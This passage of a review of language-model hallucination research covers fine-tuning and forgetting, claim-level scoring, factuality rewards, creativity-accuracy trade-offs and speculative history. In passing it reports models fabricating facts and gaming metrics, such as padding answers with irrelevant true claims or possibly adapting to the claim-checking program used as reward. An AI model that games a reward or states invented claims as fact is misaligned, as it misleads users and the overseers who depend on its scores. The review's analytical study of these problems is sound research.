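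Gekhman and colleagues (2024) thought learned guessing also explained why the model in the earlier study became wrong about facts it knew. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) and reached a different view. They found the same effect in newer models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. In the smallest model, accuracy on well-known facts outside the training set peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned unknown facts. Training on known facts alone caused no such fall.

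To find out why learning new facts makes models forget old ones, Kaplan and colleagues trained models on invented facts about places. Some places had plausible names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb42". The plausible names caused forgetting that grew with the number of new facts, while the codes caused almost none, even with a million facts. After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, a model made errors about real cities such as Milan. Names and codes should have done similar harm if the model were simply learning to answer without knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mainly interfere with similar facts already stored. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a related finding, that newly learned answers become more likely even in irrelevant contexts.

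This is good evidence against guessing as the main cause of *forgetting*, but it doesn't refute Kang and colleagues. Kaplan and colleagues counted errors only on questions the model could answer before fine-tuning, whereas the blind guess happens on questions it could not answer. The same model could do both, forgetting where Milan is and guessing where Benedict is.

Forgetting was fairly easy to reduce. Kaplan and colleagues added a penalty for moving the model's probabilities away from those of a saved earlier copy. This method, *self-distillation*, cut the fall in accuracy from 15 points to about 2, while the model learned nearly as many new facts. They also tested it on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on known facts by 7.4 points from the peak, and self-distillation lowered it by 1.7, with no loss in the quality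 of replies. Forgetting therefore also occurs with realistic data, at about half the size, though this test used a model with only 1.5 billion parameters.

### Scoring a long answer claim by claim

A biography can contain forty claims, some true and some false, so marking the whole text right or wrong loses most of the information. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split a text into short statements that each contain one piece of information, then check each against a source such as Wikipedia. If $A_y$ is the list of claims in reply $y$, its score is

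$$f(y) = \frac{\text{number of claims in } A_y \text{ that the source supports}}{|A_y|}.$$

A model's FActScore is its average score over the prompts it answers. Suppose a model writes that Thierry Henry, born in 1931, is a French footballer who played for Arsenal and for England's youth teams. That sentence makes five claims, one each about his birth year, nationality and profession, and one about each of the two teams. The birth year and the England claim are false.

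| Version of the reply | True claims | False claims | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five claims | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| Without the England claim | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| Without either false claim | 3 | 0 | 100% |
| Only "Henry is French" | 1 | 0 | 100% |

The formula measures *precision*, the share of claims in a reply that are right, and does not account for how much the reply leaves out. The biography in the earlier example has seven details that are 99% likely to be right and three that are 60% likely, so its expected score is 87%. Dropping the three doubtful details raises the expected score to 99% but removes 1.8 true details on average.

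Min and colleagues point this out themselves and recommend reporting the number of claims and the share of refusals beside the score. In their results, Alpaca and Vicuna, two 7-billion-parameter chatbots from 2023, both scored about 40%, but Alpaca made 17 claims per biography and Vicuna 46. An average Alpaca biography therefore contained roughly 7 true claims and 10 false ones, and an average Vicuna biography roughly 18 true and 27 false.

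Human checkers gave the ChatGPT of early 2023 a score of 58% overall, from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. In every system they checked, claims near the end of a biography were less accurate than those near the beginning. Min and colleagues suggest that writers put widely known facts first and that early errors lead to later ones. Neither effect would show up in tests with short answers.

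### Human answers or the model's own

If training on unfamiliar answers causes hallucination, a model might do better training on its own answers, even if people would write more accurate ones. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested this with biographies in *FLAME*. They had Llama 2 write some from memory and others with retrieved passages in its input, then trained separate copies of the model on each set. Some copies received *preference training*, which raises the probability of a chosen answer relative to a rejected one.

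| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | FActScore | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning, from memory | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Before fine-tuning, with retrieved passages | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Fine-tuned on biographies from memory | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Fine-tuned on biographies with retrieval | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| Preference-trained to favour retrieval over memory | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

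Models trained on the more accurate biographies were less accurate. The gap after fine-tuning was small, 2.2 points on 183 people, but the result of preference training is hard to dismiss. The preference-trained model learned to write like a model that had looked things up, and nearly three quarters of the claims it wrote from memory were false.

To fine-tune a general assistant, Lin and colleagues had a model sort 3,200 requests into those that needed factual answers, such as a history of coffee, and those that did not, such as a story about a pig who goes to the moon. They used the model's own answers for the factual requests and human answers for the rest. Compared with training the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on human answers throughout, this lowered false claims per biography from 26.8 to 19.5 and true ones only from 21.1 to 19.9. On another set of factual requests, the score did not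 improve (54.4 with human answers throughout, 54.2 with the mix).

A later comparison found no benefit. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) applied the method to the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 and got a FActScore of 33.4 on biographies, compared with 34.1 when they trained on human answers. A small model's own answers contain many errors, and training on them may reinforce those errors.

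Becker and colleagues instead edit the human answers. Their program splits each answer into claims and writes five questions about each factual claim. The untuned model answers every question twice. The program keeps a factual claim if at least two of its questions get a matching answer and no more than two get a contradictory one. It always keeps opinions and other claims that need no factual knowledge. Another model then rewrites the answer without the rejected claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left. The program kept about 79% of the factual claims.

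| Qwen 3, 500 biographies | FActScore | Refusals | True claims | Share of claims true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers | 34.1 | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| Edited human answers | 76.4 | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

Much of the jump from 34.1 to 76.4 comes from how this study counts refusals. Min and colleagues leave them out of the average, while Becker and colleagues score each one as 100%. Without refusals, the two averages would be about 34 and 52. Part of the remaining gain could come from dropping the most obscure people, who are the hardest to write about.

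The training was still useful. It halved the number of true claims, but it cut false ones from about 9,000 to 2,000, and almost all the refusals were on subjects where the ordinary model hallucinated. Becker and colleagues describe the result as a more conservative way of responding, and say it should not be read as better writing at equal coverage.

### Rewards for longer answers

After supervised fine-tuning, developers often train assistants to produce replies that people or other models rate highly. Raters tend to prefer long, detailed replies.

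Lin and colleagues measured how this preference affects accuracy. When they trained the larger Llama 2 on ordinary preferences, its biographies became about a fifth longer. True claims per biography rose from 21.1 to 24.6 and false ones from 26.8 to 35.0, so each additional true claim came with more than two additional false ones. On general requests, a judge based on GPT-4 still preferred the new model's replies 73% of the time.

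The full method combines the sorted training answers with extra preferences for accurate replies. It produced 25.9 true and 28.5 false claims per biography, and the judge rated it about as helpful as the standard version. That is more true claims and fewer false ones than with ordinary preference training, but still nine more false claims than before any preference training.

A *reward model*, which is trained to score replies, can also have gaps in its knowledge. Kang and colleagues found that a reward model overrated unfamiliar claims if it had learned from a stronger model's replies. Many of those claims were true but beyond the reward model's knowledge, so it learned to give high scores to claims it could not judge. The researchers then trained a reward model on replies from the same Llama 2 model it was built on. That model's replies about unfamiliar subjects were mostly wrong, so the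 reward model learned to score unfamiliar claims low. Training with this second reward model raised the share of true claims in biographies to 64%, compared with 53% with the ordinary reward model and 47% with supervised fine-tuning alone. For plots of films and books, the figures were 80%, 54% and 45%.

When asked about *Sam and Friends*, the supervised model invented a furry yellow dog that lives with a boy named Jimmy. The model trained with cautious rewards described it only as a series of short films featuring puppets, which is much less detailed but much closer to the truth.

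### Precision, detail and relevance

*Reinforcement learning* lets a model write several replies to a request, scores them, and makes the better ones more likely. It has made models much better at mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result, but long factual answers have not benefited in the same way. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) compared two reasoning models with similar models that don't reason at length. Across six sets of requests for long answers, 44.7% of claims from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 were true, compared with 55.0% from DeepSeek-V3. The figures were 38.3% for the reasoning model QwQ and 51.4% for Qwen 2.5.

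Chen and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics and code neglects factual accuracy. One possible reason, described in *FARCA* (2026), is that a chain of reasoning can earn a reward for a correct final answer even if it contains guesses or fabricated claims.

Rewarding precision directly has its own problems. A model can score well by making one safe claim, or by writing true sentences about something else. In an early experiment, a model asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" replied that Wildes was an immigration attorney, then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law. Chen and colleagues therefore designed a reward with three parts:

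$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \ln(1+F) + \mu B.$$

$T$ is the number of claims in the reply, and $F$ is the number of those claims that a program finds to be supported by Google search results. The first term rewards precision, and the second rewards detail. $B$ is 1 if another model rates the reply above one from the original model, and 0 otherwise, so the third term rewards relevance and general quality. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the balance among the three terms.

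In a hypothetical comparison of two replies about Wildes, the judge prefers the one that makes ten true claims about him over the one that makes forty true claims, mostly about immigration law.

| Weights | Ten relevant claims | Forty mostly irrelevant claims |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0, μ = 0 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| λ = 0, μ = 0.1 | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1 | 1.25 | 1.35 |

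With the relevance term, the better reply scores higher unless the weight on detail is too high. The experiments followed the same pattern. Chen and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on about 7,000 factual requests. The table gives averages over the six test sets, and its last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's reply to the original model's.

| Reward | Share of claims true | True claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred |
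|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Chen and colleagues' main result uses the version with precision and relevance, which gives detail no weight. It still made 23% more true claims than the original model. The "+1" in the precision term may have helped, because a reply with one true claim scores only 0.5, while one with ten scores 0.91.

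This training reduced false claims without reducing true ones, unlike the editing in Becker and colleagues' study. Precision and detail therefore don't always conflict, at least when a model starts with as many errors as this one did. About a third of its claims were still unsupported after training. No person checked the results, and the evaluation used a version of the same claim-checking program as the reward, so some of the gain may come from the model adapting to how that program scores claims.

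A reward can also make abstaining worthwhile. In one of Kang and colleagues' tests, a right answer earned 2 points, a wrong one lost 3 and "I don't know" earned 0, so answering had a higher expected score than abstaining only if the model had more than a 60% chance of being right. Models trained this way abstained more as questions became less familiar. Models trained to lose 3 points for "I don't know" as well guessed instead. *KARL* (2026) describes a more recent method, TruthRL, that also scores right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, and says that methods without an explicit reward for abstaining often keep hallucinating.

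### Rates in recent models

Published hallucination rates for long answers vary widely, partly because tests differ in how obscure their subjects are and in whether models decline to answer.

| Test | Model | Unsupported claims | Requests declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about Wikipedia topics | GPT-4o | 29% | 0.1% |
| Questions about Wikipedia topics | Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 43% | 9% |
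| 500 varied subjects, half without a Wikipedia page | Qwen 3 Instruct, 4 billion parameters | 14% | 17% |
| 500 biographies | Qwen 3 Instruct, 4 billion parameters | 40% | 49% |

The first two rows come from Bang and colleagues, who tested models from 2024. The others are Becker and colleagues' figures from August 2026 for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version of its Qwen 3 model. That small model declined to write about half of the people it was asked about, yet two fifths of its claims about the rest contained errors.

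A February 2026 test of leading commercial models gave more encouraging results, but it was very narrow. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked roughly thirty models for a biography of himself and counted the false statements. He is a computer scientist who is not widely known, and he could check every claim from memory. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 made no errors, GPT-5.1 made two, Gemini 3 Pro made four, and Grok 4 made at least nine, including invented awards and an interest in photography. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

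One biography per model is not enough to rank the models, and the much older GPT-4o-mini also made no errors. Length probably matters too. The shortest biography, from GPT-5 nano, had no errors, while the longest was eight times as long and had at least ten. *HalluScore* (2026) reports a similar pattern in answers to Arabic questions. Among the models with the fewest errors, those that wrote answers of about 20 to 25 words were more often partly wrong than those that wrote about eight words or fewer.

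The clearest recent change is in how often models decline to answer. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested models on short questions about very obscure facts. When GPT-4.1 did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 98% to 99% of the time and refused the rest. The small GPT-5 models gave wrong answers in only 3% to 4% of such cases, and Claude models averaged 11%.

A model can decline an obscure question more easily than it can leave one doubtful claim out of a long answer. Claude Opus 4.5 made no errors about Monperrus, but it often hallucinated in the long conversations that Fan and colleagues studied, even with web search.

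## Story writing and trivia accuracy in the same model

The same network writes an assistant's stories and biographies, so a tendency to invent could carry over from one to the other. Improving a model's fiction might then make its factual writing less accurate.

Random word choice can increase both variety and error, but that does not show whether a model uses the same internal mechanisms to write stories and to get facts wrong. Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026) looked for shared mechanisms in two small models, Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion), in *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*.

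### Disabling the parts that matter for stories

Both models are transformers, which process text in layers. Each layer has *attention heads*, which bring in information from earlier words, and a *feed-forward block*, which processes each word's information separately. Every head and block adds a list of numbers to a running total, and the model predicts the next word from the final total. Glazer and colleagues treated each head and each quarter of a feed-forward block as a separate part, because disabling a whole block damaged the models' language too much.

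They disabled a part of the model by replacing its output with its average output over a reference set of text, a method called *mean ablation*. The part then contributes the same numbers whatever the text is about.

Glazer and colleagues disabled one part of each model at a time and had the model write stories for two tests. In Creative Short Story, a model gets three words, such as "petrol", "diesel" and "pump", and writes up to five sentences that use them all. A program then measures *surprise*, which is how far the meaning shifts from each sentence to the next. In CS4, a model revises a story to meet between 7 and 39 requirements, and GPT-4 judges its creativity. One task is about identical twins who live far apart, and requires a case of mistaken identity. The researchers ranked the parts by how much each test's score fell without them, averaged the two rankings, and selected the top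 ten parts in each model.

They then disabled each of these ten parts while the models answered 2,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and 2,000 questions from Natural Questions, which people had typed into a search engine. For comparison, they did the same with 200 parts chosen at random. Disabling several of the ten story-writing parts raised accuracy on both sets of questions far more than disabling a random part usually did.

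General damage to the models does not explain this. With the parts disabled, both models predicted ordinary text almost as well as before, and their answers stayed about the same length.

Glazer and colleagues show results only for the story-writing parts that beat the random ones. Their appendix gives corrected answers for four of the ten parts in Llama and five in Qwen, which suggests about half had no unusual effect on accuracy. A fairer test would compare the average effect of all ten with that of the random parts. The published result supports the claim that *some* parts useful for stories also contribute to factual errors, but not that story writing in general does.

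The 45 corrected answers in the appendix suggest that the errors these parts were causing were more like mixing up related facts than inventing a character. Most of the wrong answers are real names closely associated with the right one. Qwen first named Eugene Cernan as the first American to walk in space, and with one part disabled it correctly named Edward White. It placed the 2006 football World Cup in Italy, which won the tournament, and disabling any of three different parts changed the answer to Germany, which hosted it.

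A few answers were true before they were corrected. Qwen first answered "clothing" when asked what hobble, pencil and dirndl are types of, which is true but does not match the expected "skirt". When asked for the decade when the New Model Army was created, it first gave the correct year, 1645. The study counts both as hallucinations because it requires a short answer that matches the reference. *Collaborative decoding of critical tokens for boosting factuality of large language models* (2024) uses a looser test on the same two sets of questions, accepting any reply that contains the right answer. Repeating the ablations with that test would show whether the gains also appear when models answer freely.

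### Steering towards and away from creative writing

In a second experiment, Glazer and colleagues pushed the whole network towards or away from creative writing. They took 50 sets of three words and wrote two prompts for each. The creative prompt asked for an unusual story and ruled out the most obvious plot, so the story about petrol, diesel and a pump could not be about filling up at a petrol station. The standard prompt asked for a straightforward story. They recorded the running total at one of the middle layers, averaged it over each story, and subtracted the average for standard stories from the average for creative ones. The result, $v$, is a direction in the model's internal space. At every word the model generated, they then changed the running total $h$ to

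$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

A positive strength $\alpha$ pushes the model towards creative writing, and a negative one pushes it away.

| Strength α | Llama, TriviaQA accuracy | Llama, surprise | Qwen, TriviaQA accuracy | Qwen, surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 54.2% | 0.039 | 50.0% | 0.058 |
| −1 | 51.1% | 0.047 | 49.5% | 0.072 |
| 0 | 50.2% | 0.051 | 45.0% | 0.079 |
| +1 | 46.2% | 0.053 | 37.5% | 0.078 |
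| +2 | 44.0% | 0.057 | 33.8% | 0.083 |

Between the two extremes, accuracy fell by 10 points in Llama and 16 in Qwen while the stories became more surprising. This is better evidence of a causal link than a correlation between outputs, because a single change inside the model affected both measures. Pushing a model in an arbitrary direction might lower its accuracy, but pushing it the opposite way would be less likely to raise its accuracy.

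The trade-off between surprise and accuracy was very uneven, though. At a strength of +1, Qwen lost 7.5 points of accuracy and its stories became no more surprising. At −1.5, Llama's surprise score fell from 0.051 to 0.036 with no gain in accuracy. The paper's main graph obscures this because it scales both measures to the same height, so a small rise in surprise looks as large as a big fall in accuracy.

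The effect also accounts for only a small part of the models' errors. Without steering, Llama got 49.8% of the questions wrong, and the strongest steering away from creativity lowered that to 45.8%. Qwen's error rate fell from 55.0% to 50.0%. More than nine tenths of the errors remained in both models, so most must have other causes, such as facts the models never learned.

Glazer and colleagues also computed a hallucination direction from 500 trivia questions by subtracting the average internal state for right answers from the average for wrong ones. They compared it with the creativity direction using *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity was 0.74 in Qwen and 0.69 in Llama.

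As a control, they computed a direction for positive versus negative sentiment from film reviews. In Llama, it was nearly unrelated to the other two (−0.07 with creativity and −0.13 with hallucination). In Qwen, the figures were −0.46 and −0.39, which are too large to call unrelated. Two directions in Qwen can evidently be fairly similar or fairly opposed without an obvious reason, so 0.74 is a little less impressive than it looks. Sentiment does not explain the match, however. If $a$ and $b$ are the similarities of the two directions to sentiment, and $s$ is their similarity to each other, then removing the sentiment component from both leaves a similarity of

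$$\frac{s - ab}{\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}}.$$

This comes to about 0.69 in both models.

### Creativity or avoiding the obvious

Unlike the standard prompt, the creative prompt both asked for originality and ruled out the most likely plot. The direction $v$ may partly represent an instruction to avoid the obvious. On a trivia question, the obvious answer is usually the model's best guess, so pushing the model away from it would lower accuracy even if storytelling were unrelated to factual errors.

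The same interpretation could explain why the two directions are similar. Models tend to be less confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones, so the hallucination direction may partly represent that the model is producing unlikely text, which the creative prompt also leads it to do.

Glazer and colleagues also had the models suggest unusual uses for common objects and, in a second test, list words with unrelated meanings. Steering towards creativity raised Llama's score on the first test from 19.3 to 28.6 and Qwen's on the second from 68.1 to 73.7. But both tests reward avoiding the obvious answer, so the gains could come from that or from greater creativity.

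Better-matched prompts could test whether storytelling itself lowers trivia accuracy. Researchers could compute one direction from pairs of story prompts that differ only in how imaginative the story should be, and another from dull tasks that forbid the obvious answer, such as naming a colour other than red or blue. If the second direction lowered trivia accuracy as much as the first, storytelling would not be the cause. The ablation experiment is less open to this objection because half of its ranking came from CS4, which does not rule out the obvious plot.

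### Three methods that reduce hallucination

In *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) tested three methods of reducing hallucination on Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They expected the methods to make the models less creative, but found that the effect depended on the method, which suggests that creativity and hallucination can be separated.

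*Chain of Verification* has a model check its own draft. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, describe four steps:

1. The model drafts an answer. Asked for politicians born in New York, it lists Hillary Clinton.
2. It writes questions that would test the draft, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
3. It answers these questions, in the better versions without seeing the draft, because a model that can see its own error tends to repeat it. This time it answers Chicago.
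4. It rewrites the draft, leaving Clinton out.

On list questions like this one, a version of the method reduced the average number of wrong names per answer from 2.95 to 0.68, but it also reduced the number of correct names from 0.59 to 0.38.

*DoLa* changes how the model picks words. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, start from the observation that factual knowledge tends to appear in a model's later layers. Their program reads off a prediction from an early layer as well as the final one, and favours words that became more likely in between. If $q_N(w)$ is a word's probability at the final layer and $q_M(w)$ its probability at the early one, the word's score is

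$$\ln \frac{q_N(w)}{q_M(w)}.$$

Suppose a model has to name the capital of Washington State, which is Olympia. The probabilities below are invented.

| Word | Early layer | Final layer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 40% | 42% | 0.05 |
| Olympia | 5% | 35% | 1.95 |
| Tacoma | 0.1% | 3% | 3.40, but discarded |

Seattle is a plausible word at every layer, while Olympia gains most of its probability in the later layers, so DoLa scores Olympia higher. Tacoma would score even higher, because a tiny probability can grow many times over and still be tiny. DoLa therefore discards any word less than a tenth as likely as the top word at the final layer. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, DoLa raised the share of answers that were both true and informative by 12 to 17 percentage points in four sizes of Llama.

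The third method was retrieval. Banerjee and colleagues tested it only on programming problems, because a story has no obvious set of documents to search.

They measured *convergent creativity*, which means meeting the requirements of a task well, and *divergent creativity*, which means producing unusual or varied work. None of the methods changed convergent creativity much. The table shows how each method changed divergent creativity, compared with the same model without the method.

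| Method | Programming: techniques no human solution used | Stories: varied wording |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of Verification | Up to 12.5% higher in the smallest Llama, 2% to 4% higher in two other models, mixed in Mistral | 5% to 8% higher in two Llama models, about 2% higher in Mistral |
| DoLa | Mostly 0.5% to 2.5% lower | Up to 8% lower in the smallest Llama, 2% to 3% lower in two others |
| Retrieval | Between 5% lower and 3% higher | Not tested |

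Banerjee and colleagues measured how three methods that reduce errors elsewhere affect creativity scores. They did not measure hallucination in these outputs, so their results don't show how many errors a model avoids for a given loss of creativity.

The gains from Chain of Verification may also have little to do with verification. A story contains few claims that a model could check, so the method mostly lets the model reconsider its draft. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that asking questions leads the model to explore more widely, but they did not test which step helped. Simply asking a model to revise its story would be a useful comparison. A newer version of the method, described in *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), would suit stories even less. It answers its check questions from retrieved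 documents and flags whatever it can't verify, so it would flag nearly everything in a short story.

DoLa's losses may have a simple explanation too, since its cut-off removed unlikely words while the models without DoLa drew from their full range. Removing unlikely words usually reduces variety by itself, so a fair comparison would apply the same cut-off to both.

Banerjee and colleagues instead suspect that DoLa suppresses early layers that support creativity. They trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's internal activity whether it would write an unusual program, and the early layers gave the best predictions. Boosting the five most predictive layers and suppressing the five least predictive raised divergent creativity in Llama and Qwen without lowering convergent creativity. They did not check whether this also made the models less factually accurate, which would have tested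 the trade-off directly.

The story-writing parts in Glazer and colleagues' appendix are in layers 10 to 17, near the middle of the network. Both studies include Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, so the different locations probably reflect different methods and ideas of creativity.

### What the creativity scores count

For stories, Banerjee and colleagues equate divergent creativity with a lack of repeated phrases. They count sequences of two, three and four words and multiply the three shares of sequences that are different:

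$$\text{diversity} = \prod_{n=2}^{4} \frac{\text{different } n\text{-word sequences}}{\text{all } n\text{-word sequences}}.$$

A 100-word story that uses the phrase "the old lighthouse keeper" five times and repeats nothing else scores 0.77. A list of 100 different words scores a perfect 1. Longer stories tend to score lower because common pairs such as "of the" recur, so a method can raise the score just by making stories shorter. The formula measures repetition only within a story, so a model could score well while generating the same story every time.

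The other measures have similar gaps.

| Measure | What raises the score | What else could raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | Large shifts in meaning between sentences | Sentences that have nothing to do with each other |
| Judgment by GPT-4 | Writing that GPT-4 considers creative | A style that GPT-4 happens to favour |
| Different word sequences | Few repeated phrases | A shorter story, or one with no plot |
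| New programming techniques | Techniques absent from about 30 human solutions | A program that does not work |
| Unusual uses for objects | Uses far from the normal one | Uses that would fail in practice |

Glazer and colleagues note that the surprise measure agrees well with experts' ratings of creativity, so it is probably better than its definition suggests. The programming measure is weaker than it sounds, because its formula includes no test of whether the program runs correctly; only the measure of convergent creativity requires that.

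An earlier study by He, Zhang and Cheng (2025), which Glazer and colleagues cite as evidence of a trade-off, defines hallucination and creativity very differently. It had models produce answers from different layers by skipping the later ones. It measured hallucination as the share of answers that were wrong, and creativity as the variety among the correct ones. By these definitions, an invented lighthouse keeper would be an error and could never count as creative.

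When a question has only one correct answer, variety among correct replies can also be superficial. TriviaQA accepts several names for the same answer, so a model could add variety by calling someone Edward White in one reply and Ed White in another. The study therefore provides evidence about how models answer questions, but little about how they write fiction.

### Separate settings for stories and facts

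Together, these studies support only the claim that, in two small models, some of the mechanisms that make stories surprising also contribute to some wrong answers to trivia questions. Glazer and colleagues go further and call the trade-off a structural property of how the models represent and generate text. But both models were already trained when the experiments began, so the overlap could come from their training rather than from the design of language models. Larger models might also separate the two abilities more.

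Other evidence suggests that the trade-off depends on what one changes. Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Heaven-Sent or Hell-Bent?*, asked six models for new ideas on 100 scientific problems. Language models sorted the replies into useful inventions, defective inventions and the rest, and people checked the classifications. Lowering the temperature reduced both kinds of invention in all five models with an adjustable temperature. A looser prompt that encouraged innovation instead raised the share of useful inventions and lowered the share of defective ones in all six models. For GPT-4o, useful inventions rose from 9.6% to 18.6% of replies and defective ones fell from 1.3% to 0.5%.

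The definitions probably account for part of that result. A reply counted as defective only if it also lacked innovation or practical use, so making replies more original would take some out of that group even if their errors remained. Still, a fixed trade-off would predict more defective replies under the looser prompt, and that rise did not occur. In *Building Bridges of Thought*, Su, Tsao and Chiang used a database of linked concepts to guide a model's associations, and they also report more creative output with no loss of factual accuracy.

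Even if the trade-off in Glazer and colleagues' models is real, a developer may be able to avoid it by using a different steering strength for each request, since steering happens while the model is running. With a strength of −2 for trivia and 0 for stories, Llama would get 54.2% of the trivia questions right, more than it does without steering, and its stories would be no less creative, with the same surprise score of 0.051.

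Glazer and colleagues suggest designs with separate creative and factual modes but did not build one. Dhuliawala, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) came closest to testing such a design in *Adaptive Decoding via Latent Preference Optimization*. They left an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 unchanged and added a small network that reads the model's internal state and chooses one of six temperatures, from 0 to 1. To train this network, they generated several replies to each prompt at different temperatures and rewarded the choice that led to the best reply.

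The added network learned to pick low temperatures for mathematics and high ones for stories. It set the temperature to 0 for a question about the capital of Guinea-Bissau and to 1 for a story about a bitter rivalry. On average across mathematics, stories and general requests, its replies beat those from every fixed temperature, although they won only 51% to 55% of the comparisons on general requests.

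Another version chose a new temperature for every word. In stories where each sentence had to begin with "Ab", the temperature averaged 0.21 for the first word of a sentence and 0.55 for the rest. A model can therefore switch between lower and higher temperatures within a sentence. But this method changes only how the model samples words, and the study did not measure accuracy on trivia. None of these studies tested whether separating the internal parts would make a model both more accurate and more creative.

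Requests that mix fact and fiction would be the hardest test of a model with separate modes for each, because it would have to switch to the factual mode for a single name and then switch back. *Unleashing the Emergent Cognitive Synergy in Large Language Models* (2023) describes a task in which a model writes a coherent story that includes the correct answers to five or ten trivia questions. When prompted to reason first, GPT-4 planned these stories reasonably well, but the finished stories still contained factual errors. The task's score counts only the correct answers, so a full test would also have to judge the story.

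## Invented science concepts and gaps in archives

A scientist who asks a language model for a new hypothesis wants something that no source contains. A historian may ask it what could have happened in a year from which no letters survive. In both cases the user has asked the model to go beyond its source, and there is no known answer to compare the output with, so readers may not be able to tell a useful invention from a worthless one by the text alone.

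### New concepts in science

In *Deep Research*, a survey of AI systems that search for sources and write reports, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) list the boundary between novelty and hallucination among the field's open challenges. They suggest scoring an idea for novelty and separately checking whether it is valid.

Novelty alone can't identify a good idea, because nonsense is often new. Suppose one model generates the hypothesis that an existing drug might slow a disease because both involve a certain protein, and another generates the same hypothesis about a protein that does not exist. Both hypotheses are new, but only the first rests on facts that a reader can look up. Shi and colleagues distinguish *generative novelty* (new combinations or perspectives) from *deductive novelty* (conclusions that follow logically from known facts). Both hypotheses are generative, so someone still has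 to check the facts they rest on and test whether the drug works.

How much a user gains from such proposals depends on how well they can judge them. Suppose that 100 of a model's 2,000 proposals (5%) are useful, and that the user recognises 80 of those. The table shows how the result changes with the share of the other 1,900 that the user wrongly accepts.

| Other proposals wrongly accepted | Total accepted | Share of accepted proposals that are useful |
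|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,030 | 8% |
| 20% | 460 | 17% |
| 5% | 175 | 46% |
| 1% | 99 | 81% |

Even a user who accepts only one in twenty of the bad proposals ends up with more bad ones than useful ones. If a user can't tell the two apart, they accept both at the same rate, and useful proposals remain 5% of those accepted. Generating more proposals doesn't help that user, because the good and bad ones increase together. It does help someone who has a quick, reliable test for discarding the bad ones.

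Shi and colleagues suggest testing a system's ideas by giving it only documents published before a certain date, then checking whether later publications confirm the ideas. The model's training data would also have to end before that date, since the model could otherwise repeat a discovery from memory. If the model could not have seen the discovery, a match between its idea and later research is better evidence that the idea is good than a judge's impression.

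Checking a model's proposals against later papers can overrate or underrate them. A model that makes thousands of proposals will match some later papers by luck, so the number of misses matters as much as the number of matches. Scientists also often discuss an idea for years before publishing it under its final name, and those discussions may be in the training data. But a proposal that matches no later paper may still be right if nobody has tried it yet.

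### Missing events in historical records

Archives leave out many people, often because record keepers thought them unimportant. The scholar Saidiya Hartman proposed *critical fabulation* in 2008 as a response to such gaps in the archives of slavery. The writer uses the surviving records to tell a story about what might have happened to someone the archive barely mentions. The story has to stay close to the evidence, and the writer must not present speculation as fact.

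Sui, Duede and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Confabulation*, tested whether language models could help with this work. They chose 156 little-known people who appear in the Black Writing and Thought Collection, an archive of 20,686 documents from the early 1700s onwards. OpenAI's model o3 read the documents about each person and wrote a timeline of dated events, each described in one sentence, with a median of six events per timeline. The researchers then hid one event at a time and had other models fill the gap, using the rest of the timeline and the missing event's date.

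Three experts in African American studies checked 30 of the timelines. They found 98.3% of the event summaries correct, but only two thirds of the timelines included the person's most significant events.

A model trained on the documents could have memorised the answer. To prevent this, Sui and colleagues searched the whole training set of OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data is public, for every sentence in the archive. They removed each document with 100 or more matches, about a fifth of the total. They then had OLMo 2 continue passages from the removed and remaining documents. Its continuations were slightly closer to the real text for the removed documents (0.30 against 0.28 on a scale of word similarity), as one would expect if it had memorised some of them. They also excluded people whose names appeared 100 times or more in the training set.

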